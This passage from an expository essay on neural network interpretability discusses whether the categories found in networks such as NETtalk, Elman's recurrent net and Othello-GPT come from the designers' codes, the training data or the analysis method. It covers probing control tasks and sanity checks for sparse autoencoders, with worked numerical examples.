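If we now present Louie's pattern, the sum at unit 1 is 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8. The other units give 8 or −8, with the same signs as in Louie's pattern, so the memory returns Louie multiplied by 8. When a matrix only rescales a pattern in this way, the pattern is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The general calculation is

WL = L(L·L) + D(D·L) + H(H·L) = 8L

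L·L is 8 because each of the eight products is 1. D·L and H·L are both 0 because any two of the patterns agree on four units and disagree on the other four. By the same reasoning, WD = 8D and WH = 8H.

Verschure calculated the eigenvectors of his trained weights. Only three had eigenvalues noticeably different from zero, and these matched the nephews' patterns apart from small errors and one reversed sign. He concluded that the dimensions of the memory "are exactly the patterns we have put in".

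This neat match depended on the nephews being stored with unequal strength. In Verschure's model, the three eigenvectors accounted for 76%, 19% and 5% of the total. He does not explain the difference, but his nephews appeared one after another and the weights decayed at each step, so equal strengths were never guaranteed. In the hand-worked version, all three eigenvalues are 8, which means that mixtures of the nephews are eigenvectors too:

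W(L + D) = 8L + 8D = 8(L + D)

The mixture L + D is [2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, −2], which is not the pattern of any nephew. The mixture L − D works just as well, and so does any other rotation of the three patterns within the space they span. Someone with only the weights could discover that the memory has three dimensions, but not which directions in that space represent the nephews.

Unequal eigenvalues do not always solve this problem. Verschure's patterns were also at right angles to one another, but the nephews look nearly identical, so more realistic patterns would overlap. Suppose the memory stores two patterns, p and q, that agree on six units and disagree on two, so that p·q = 4. The eigenvectors are then p + q, with an eigenvalue of 12, and p − q, with an eigenvalue of 4. The first represents what the two nephews have in common and the second represents how they differ, but neither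 is a pattern the designer put in.

The example supports Verschure's claim that the weights depend entirely on the designer's patterns. It gives less support to the idea that the weights preserve those patterns as separate items. Verschure could recognise the nephews in his eigenvectors because he already knew what to look for.

### The frame-of-reference problem

Verschure argues that researchers commit a category error in which "the ontology of the designer is mistaken for that of the model". An ontology is the set of categories that someone uses to describe a subject. In his account, the designer describes a task in symbols, translates the symbols into activation patterns and trains a network on them. The designer then uses the same symbols to interpret the regularities in the trained network. Verschure considers this circular and rejects NETtalk as evidence for Smolensky's theory that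 symbols emerge from subsymbols.

This error stems from what William Clancey called the frame-of-reference problem. A description of an intelligent system may reflect the point of view of its designer, an outside observer or the system itself, and these are easy to confuse. Verschure's example is an expert system, a program that imitates a human specialist. An engineer watches the specialist at work and divides the subject into categories, which are based on the engineer's experience, not on anything the program has encountered. The categories are fixed, so the program may fail on a case that fits none of them. Similarly, NETtalk could never learn to produce a sound that its articulatory features could not describe.

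An observer who interprets behaviour afterwards can make the same mistake. Verschure recalls Noam Chomsky's criticism of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to properties of a stimulus. If a person looks at a red chair and says "red", the behaviourist can attribute the response to the chair's redness, and if the person says "chair", to its "chairness". Because the behaviourist chooses the property after hearing the response, the explanation can't predict what the person will say. The label on a cluster of hidden activations has the same weakness if the analyst chose it only after seeing the cluster and has not tested it on anything else.

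As an alternative to NETtalk, Verschure offered a robot that learned to find a target and avoid obstacles. He and his colleagues gave it reflexes to turn away when it hit something and to turn towards the target when it detected one. It learned to associate these movements with readings from a range finder. When the researchers removed the target's signal, the robot followed the walls until it came to the opening where the target was hidden. Although it had no rule for following walls, it repeatedly turned towards the wall, because it had found targets that way before, and then turned away to avoid hitting it.

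Wall-following is a better candidate for emergence than NETtalk's vowels, since no code or target output specified it. But the designers still influenced it by arranging the robot's world so that the robot could detect its target only near a hole in a wall. During training, the robot always approached the hole alongside the wall. A designer can therefore build in a regularity without using symbols.

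Verschure wanted a comparable test for NETtalk, in which a machine with artificial eyes, ears and a vocal tract would have to learn the articulatory features for itself. That test would be needed to show that a network could develop phonetic categories from sound and movement. But changing the codes and retraining the network would be enough to find out whether NETtalk's codes produced its clusters.

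### Changing the codes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, tested whether networks with different weights and numbers of units could represent the same content. They compared the distances between activation patterns in each network rather than matching individual units, because a unit in one network may have no counterpart in another.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a network with two hidden units represents "a" as (0.1, 0.9), "e" as (0.2, 0.8) and "b" as (0.9, 0.1). Another network has a single hidden unit, with the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for the same letters.

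| Pair | Distance in the two-unit network | Distance in the one-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| "a" and "e" | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| "a" and "b" | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| "e" and "b" | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Every distance in the two-unit network is about 1.41 times the corresponding distance in the one-unit network, so the two sets of distances are perfectly correlated. By this measure, the networks represent the letters the same way.

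Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same categorisation task with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units, and the networks developed similar hidden representations. This is good evidence that a hidden layer's structure need not be a by-product of one particular input code, and it counts against any general claim that networks only reproduce their designers' encoding of the inputs.

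This result does not show that NETtalk's distinction between vowels and consonants emerged without being designed in. Laakso and Cottrell's networks all had to sort the inputs into the same categories, and NETtalk's output code already contained the distinction. Its input code had one unit for each letter and did not mark which were vowels. If shared targets lead networks to similar hidden representations despite different inputs, that is roughly what we would expect from Verschure's explanation.

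Similar distances are also weak evidence that networks reach their answers in the same way. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini developed a general version of the method in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008) to compare brains with computational models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues later showed that it can mislead researchers about mechanism. For example, if every red object in a test set is also round, a network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape will produce similar distances.

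A more direct test of Verschure's claim would give each phoneme its own output unit, as Jeffrey Elman did with words in a different network, so that the codes for any two phonemes differed by the same amount. If the vowels no longer clustered together, the articulatory codes would be the obvious explanation for the original clusters. If they still did, the codes could not be the only cause. The clusters might then come from English spelling, because a letter such as "a" has several pronunciations, nearly all of them vowels.

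### Whether a built-in category can still be the network's own

Verschure's analysis shows where the vowel–consonant distinction came from. But a network might represent a category even if its designer supplied it, just as a pupil who learns the difference between vowels and consonants from a teacher still knows it.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues that the vehicles of representation in networks such as NETtalk are clusters of hidden activation patterns, not individual units. New clusters can form during training and gain content as they form. What a cluster represents depends on the network's inputs and outputs, and partly on the circumstances in which the cluster developed. On this view, NETtalk's vowel cluster can represent vowels even though the designer chose the targets, because those targets are part of the history that gives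 the cluster its content.

Because content depends partly on history, two networks with identical weights could represent different things if one had come about by chance. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. Shea replies that whether history matters depends on why we attribute content at all, and argues that the main reasons for doing so are at least compatible with a role for history. If he is right, an analyst needs a record of how a network's designers trained it, as well as its weights and activations, to establish what it represents.

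Shea also requires that the vehicles of content correspond to causal processes inside the system. NETtalk's cluster analysis did not establish this, because it only measured average activity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested the whole network's resistance to damage by adding random amounts to its weights, and found that changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect. To test the vowel cluster specifically, researchers would have to move a hidden pattern from the vowel region to the consonant region and see whether the output changed from a vowel to a consonant.

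### What the codes leave unexplained

Verschure overstates the designers' role when he says their examples completely specified the representations NETtalk found. The codes define /k/ as a velar, unvoiced stop, but they don't specify that "c" is pronounced /k/ in "cat" and /s/ in "city". The network had to learn such patterns from examples, and its score of 78% on new text suggests it did more than memorise those examples.

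The target codes also don't explain why the vowels grouped by letter. The "a" in "father" and the "a" in "bat" share only the feature "Low", while the "e" in "Pete" and the "u" in "lute" share two features despite their different spellings. The input code partly explains the grouping, because every "a" in the middle of the window activates the same unit and so makes the same contribution to the hidden layer. But the designers coded consonants the same way, and those grouped mainly by sound.

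This difference is a better candidate for learned structure than the division between vowels and consonants. It could still reflect English spelling, in which vowel letters have unusually many pronunciations. To test this, one could train the same network on a language with more regular spelling, such as Finnish, and see whether its vowels still grouped by letter more than its consonants did.

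## Structure inherited from the training data

Unlike NETtalk, Jeffrey Elman's word-prediction network used neutral codes. Each word had its own input unit and its own output unit, so the codes contained no information about grammar or meaning. The hidden layer still separated nouns from verbs, and the most obvious remaining source of those categories is the training text.

### Elman's word-prediction network

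In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of sentences. To give it a memory of earlier words, he copied the activations of its 150 hidden units into 150 context units after each word. The context units then fed into the hidden layer together with the next word.

A program generated the training text, 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. It filled templates such as "human noun, destroying verb, fragile noun" with random words from each class. After six passes through the text, Elman compared the network's output with how often each word actually came next, given the sentence so far. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

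He then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and averaged the hidden patterns for each word over all its occurrences. Cluster analysis arranged the 29 averages in a tree, with verbs on one main branch and nouns on the other. The verbs divided by whether they took a direct object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. Within the animate nouns, humans were separate from animals, and the inanimate nouns included groups of breakable and edible things.

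Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that each hidden pattern depends heavily on the preceding words, and that words of the same category tend to follow the same words. Their averaged hidden patterns could therefore be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all of the roughly 27,000 individual patterns, and reported the same tree, with every occurrence of a word on that word's own branch. This makes Plate's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because occurrences of the same word share an input unit and might stay together in an untrained network too. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights would be a more direct check.

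Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", in a fresh set of sentences and ran them through the trained network without further learning. The averaged pattern for "zog" took the same place in the tree as "man" had. Since the network had never encountered the code for "zog", the word's position must have come from the words before it. The test shows that context alone can place a word in a category, but we would also expect this result if Plate's objection is right.

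The categories Elman found were built into the training data through the order of the words, not through their codes. His program had sorted the words into 13 classes before it generated any sentences. One class contained aggressors such as "dragon" and "monster", which could come before verbs like "smash", and Elman found a corresponding cluster of large animals.

### The same categories without a network

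In *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, Finch and Chater (1992) looked for word classes in 40 million words of online newsgroup posts. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared one or two places before or after it. They counted each of the four positions separately, which gave 600 counts per word. They then clustered the words by how similarly their counts were ranked.

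The resulting tree had branches for nouns, verbs, adjectives, pronouns, prepositions and numbers. Some of the smaller groups reflected meaning, such as countries and computing terms. Finch and Chater set aside a few items with no clear category, such as single letters, and found that less than 5% of the remaining words were on the wrong branch. They labelled the branches after seeing them, so this figure measures how uniform the groups were rather than how accurate a prediction was. When they applied a similar method to letters and asked for two groups, it separated vowels from consonants perfectly, so NETtalk's main distinction could also be found in English spelling.

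Newsgroup posts are very different from Elman's three-word sentences, but Finch and Chater cite a closer comparison by Chater and Conkey, who found that counts of word pairs in a network's own training text gave clusters as good as those from its hidden units. Redington, Chater and Finch (1998), in *Distributional Information*, later showed that the contexts in which a word appears in speech to children are also a powerful cue to the word's grammatical category.

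Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, concluded that such cluster analyses are mainly evidence about the statistics of the text a network learned from, not about the network itself. He had hoped these analyses might connect the low-level workings of networks with symbols and concepts, but worried that ordinary statistics could do the same. He acknowledged that the evidence covered only one domain, language, and one type of network.

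Thornton is right that the clusters came from the training text. His case is stronger than he realised, because a program had generated Elman's text from ready-made word classes, while Thornton describes it as raw English. But he goes too far in treating the clusters as uninformative about the network. Word counts show which regularities a network could learn, but not which it did learn. By Thornton's own account, the comparison showed something about Elman's type of network, namely that it was sampling a particular statistic.

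### From word counts to coordinates

Raw counts mix up how common a word is with the company it keeps. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) separates the two by comparing how often a word and a context occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = ln [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all word–context pairs that consist of word w and context c, while P(w) and P(c) are their separate shares. The following counts are invented:

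| Word | Near "the" | Near "sleeps" | Near "breaks" | Total | PMI with "the" | PMI with "sleeps" | PMI with "breaks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| dog | 80 | 18 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| cup | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.47 |
| plate | 80 | 2 | 18 | 100 | 0 | −1.61 | 0.59 |
| Total | 240 | 30 | 30 | 300 | | | |

"Cat" appears in 50 of the 300 pairs and "sleeps" in 30, so by chance they would occur together 50 × 30 / 300 = 5 times. They occur together 8 times, so their PMI is ln(8/5) = 0.47. "The" has a PMI of zero with every word, because it is equally common near all of them.

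If we treat each row of raw counts as a point, "cat" is closer to "cup" (a distance of 8.5) than to "dog" (41), because "cat" and "cup" are equally rare. If we use the PMI values instead, "cat" is 0.70 from "dog" and 1.96 from "cup". The words now form an animate group and an inanimate group, although nobody labelled the words as either.

Some neural networks learn a version of this table without anyone calculating it. The word2vec program gives each word a vector **w** and each context a vector **c**. In its "negative sampling" version, it learns to tell real word–context pairs from random ones, using the sigmoid of the dot product **w·c** as the probability that a pair is real. For every real pair it sees k random pairs, so a given pair turns up as real at a rate of P(w, c) and as random at a rate of k × P(w) × P(c). The best possible dot product is the logarithm of the ratio between these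 rates:

**w·c** = ln [ P(w, c) / (k × P(w) × P(c)) ] = PMI(w, c) − ln k

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg published this result in 2014 in *Neural word embedding as implicit matrix factorization*. Factorising a table means writing it as the product of two smaller tables, which here hold the word vectors and the context vectors. The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions. With k = 5, the shift subtracts 1.61 from every cell of the example. This doesn't change the distances between rows, so the two groups stay the same.

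*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how later researchers extended this insight to models that predict the next token. Each row of the table then stands for a whole preceding context, and most cells are empty because most contexts are followed by only a few different words.

### Why the months form a circle

Language models represent the months of the year as points arranged roughly in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to a symmetry in ordinary text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar.

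An invented example with four seasons shows how such a symmetry produces a circle. Suppose that, after we subtract the average, each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. The dot products of the word vectors must equal these numbers. The vectors spring = (1, 0), summer = (0, 1), autumn = (−1, 0) and winter = (0, −1) satisfy this, and they lie on a circle in calendar order. Any other solution is a rotation or reflection of this one.

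Karkada and colleagues proved the general result for word-embedding models. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the theory predicts a rippled curve instead of a circle. The predicted shapes closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models, though the proof doesn't cover large language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes a similar case for hierarchies of concepts.

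They also removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the circle remained in word vectors of moderate dimension. They explain this by the effect of the time of year on many other words. For example, if "snow" is common near both December and January, it connects the two months even when they never share a sentence. Removing the most obvious evidence for a category from the training data may therefore leave plenty of indirect evidence.

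Pair counts have limits as an explanation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that accounts based on them explain a static geometry, mostly in simple models, whereas a transformer changes its representation of a word from layer to layer. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the presence of something in a described scene helped a model predict the word for it. Early in training, co-occurrence accounted for much of the improvement in transformers, but later improvements no longer tracked it. This is evidence that transformers learn more than pair counts, but the extra structure could come from more complicated patterns in the same data.

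### Belief-state geometry

Some data contain structure that a table of pairs would not reveal. To study such structure, researchers train networks on text generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The network receives only the tokens. To predict them as well as possible, it has to track the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

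*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the positions in this cycle. An observer who doesn't know the starting position gives each a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, the process was either at the "always 1" position (1/3) or at the random position and happened to emit a 1 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The process then moves on one position, so the observer gives 2/3 to the random position and 1/3 to the "always 0" position.

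| Text so far | Next is always 0 | Next is always 1 | Next is random | Chance that next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The same calculation works for any such process. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, the new belief state is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

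The last two rows of the table give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after next. After "0, 1", the token after next is certain to be 0, but after "1, 0" it has a 25% chance of being 0. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this distinction and make worse predictions later.

Belief states are points in a space, and for some processes they form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on one such process, which has three hidden states. They used linear regression to look for the belief states in the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream, and found a plane in which the activations formed the predicted fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the regression found no structure, so the fractal was not simply a product of the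 regression.

The second process emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. Any two of its tokens are uncorrelated, so counting pairs of tokens would not reveal the pattern. The transformer still represented the process's belief states, spread over several layers. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variance in distances between the network's representations, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

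The data determine which distinctions a perfect predictor must make, but how it stores them depends on the architecture and on training. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the exclusive-or task perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks used these representations to update beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in six open language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted the models with long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these themselves, so the language models are unlikely to have encountered those 30 in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a network's activations, recovered the belief states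 with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

They then changed the activations in the part of the residual stream that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as the unmodified model's when the new values fitted the text, but became much worse when they substituted an unrelated belief state. Accurate predictions alone could have come from a shortcut. On four representative processes, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, was about as accurate as a predictor that used only about the last 4 to 11 tokens.

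### A board inside a network trained on moves

In the board game Othello, a player must place each disc so that it traps a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's input was a list of moves, each a token for one of 60 squares. The training data did not include the board or the colours of the discs.

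The network's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. On games that included that opening, the new network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when trained on a network with random weights.

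The linear probes failed partly because they were trained to detect the wrong categories. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network represents discs linearly as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Whether a disc is black is therefore the exclusive or of "it belongs to the opponent" and "black is about to move", which no linear probe can compute from those two features. The rules treat both players alike, so the network did not have to represent discs as black or white, as human observers describe them.

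Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. They took a game in progress, adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different state for one square, and let the network finish its calculation. They then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

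They repeated the test on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Such boards never occurred in the training games, so the network could not have learned the right moves for them there. This is good evidence that the network works out legal moves from an internal board and does not simply match sequences of past moves.

It is weaker evidence about how the network calculates the board or applies the rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a map of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. A network could instead have many narrow rules, each covering a few squares. Nanda and colleagues found hints of multiple circuits for predicting legal moves near the end of the game. A 2024 online post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, went further and argued that the network's board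 is mainly the sum of many independent rules about small parts of it, though the post could not rule out that the network also uses a more general algorithm.

These findings are compatible with the editing experiments. A patchwork of local rules can produce an accurate board that later layers use, but it may fail in situations the rules don't cover. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a related warning from 2024 that a model can pass the standard tests for a world model and still have an incoherent internal state.

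### Present in the data or used by the network

The defence of NETtalk's vowel category is also a reply to Thornton, because a network may represent a category that came from elsewhere. The Othello experiments go further by showing a network using such a category. The rules of the game shaped every training transcript, so the board's structure came from the data in a broad sense. But the network still had to calculate each position from the moves, and changing its internal board changed its answers as the rules require.

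Counting words or moves can show that a regularity is present in the data, and a probe can show that the activations contain information about it. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing the internal state that supposedly represents the category and checking whether the output changes in the way expected for that category. An equally large change to the state in an unrelated direction should not have the same effect.

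For example, in Elman's sentences many verbs can follow "woman", but only a few, such as "move" and "break", can follow "rock". An analyst could subtract the average hidden pattern for human nouns from the average for inanimate nouns, then add the result to the pattern for "woman". If the network uses animacy, its predictions should shift to "move" and "break". If they don't, the clusters may describe the text better than they describe the network's calculations.

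To find out where the category came from, researchers have to change the data instead. If Elman's program had allowed every noun to appear with every verb, a retrained network should no longer separate animate from inanimate nouns. Such a change is easy to make in artificial sentences but much harder in ordinary text, as the surviving circle of months shows.

Li and colleagues trained one Othello network on random games and another on games between expert players, and measured how much editing each square affected each network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on expert games, presumably because experts choose their moves for strategic reasons.

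## Structure produced by the method of analysis

The probes that recovered the Othello board learned from examples, as the network did, so some of their accuracy could have come from their own training rather than from structure in the network. Other tools for analysing networks raise the same problem, since they may find order in a network's activations even if training put none there.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

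To train a probe, researchers freeze the network's weights. They run sentences through the network, record the activations **h** for each word, and give each word a label, such as "noun". A linear probe calculates the vector A**h** + **b**, which contains a score for each possible label, and turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts A and **b** until the correct labels receive high probabilities. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

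A probe may tell nouns from verbs accurately because the network has separated them, or only because the activations identify the input word and the probe has memorised that "cat" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input.

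They measured this ability with control tasks. For each word in the vocabulary, they picked one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. A network has no reason to learn these arbitrary tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

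They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in its context:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate on meaningless tags. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

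Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

Low selectivity means that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that a network has grammatical categories, but it does not show that the network lacks them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are unlike real language because they always give a word the same tag, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. In real language, a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Voita and Titov (2020),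 in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, prefer to measure how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which accounts for both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity seemed misleading. The paper introduced a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper supported the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe.

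A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

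### Information the network does not need

Even a selective probe may detect information that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some networks, they used only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help the networks choose an answer.

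The researchers then probed the networks for tense. In one design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The probe could not have memorised the relevant words, because the answers in its test sentences depended on different words from those in its training sentences.

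Much of the information came from the networks' input word vectors, called embeddings, which had already been trained on word co-occurrence. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for tense in the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Information about tense was therefore largely built into these networks through their embeddings. The remaining accuracy, 11 points above chance, shows that training on the main task can also add information about tense. In separate experiments with artificial data, networks encoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to their task.

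### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only the categories that an analyst thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes an activation vector **x** from the network under study and calculates a longer list of numbers, **z**, most of which are zero. Each number in **z** is called a latent and has its own direction, **d**, in activation space. The autoencoder then adds up the directions of the active latents to reconstruct **x**:

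**z** = f(W**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + **c**

Here f is a function that sets negative values to zero, and **b** and **c** are learned constants. Training adjusts W, the directions and the constants to minimise

loss = average of [ ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest latents.

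This loss can favour a description that differs from the network's own. Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a red square is (1, 1). An autoencoder with those two directions needs two latents of 1, which sum to 2. One with an extra direction for "red square", (0.71, 0.71), needs a single latent of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. If red squares are common and the autoencoder has spare latents, it will tend to learn a separate latent for them. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that the network has a separate "red square" feature.

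### Readable features in random transformers

Researchers usually label latents by looking at the text that activates them, and often have a language model write the labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good labels are evidence of learned features. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these kept the trained word embeddings, while others had random embeddings too.

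They also made a negative control by giving the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token. This removed any consistent connection between a word and its activations.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones that had activated the latent. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one. Heap and colleagues also measured how well each autoencoder reconstructed the activations.

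For the largest model, the labelling scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The labelling scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

The latents show how a random network can score well. One latent from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes, so it followed the token rather than its meaning. A random network turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can pick the token out and a language model can describe it. The negative control supports this explanation, because the readable latents largely disappeared once tokens had no consistent vectors. Most of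 the order in the random networks therefore came from the text and should not be attributed to learning.

Heap and colleagues give a reason why random weights might preserve such order. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, **x** = D**z**, multiplying it by any matrix W gives W**x** = (WD)**z**, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. Their experiments on small artificial datasets suggested that random networks might also make their inputs sparser, but the researchers did not determine which effect matters more.

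Trained models still differed from their random versions in how many tokens each latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of a latent's activation that falls on a given token. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but generally stayed low in the random versions. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and were still easy to describe. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average labelling scores cannot show that sparse autoencoders have found learned features, not that the autoencoders fail to find them.

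### Partly random autoencoders

In a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained autoencoders with the same number of latents as features.

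When all features were equally common, a popular design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations quite well from mostly wrong directions. A simpler design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common features.

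Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. These are their results for BatchTopK in one layer:

| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
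| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights (W) fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concept column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latent to recognise a concept such as positive sentiment. Guessing would give 0.5. The editing column comes from experiments such as copying latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

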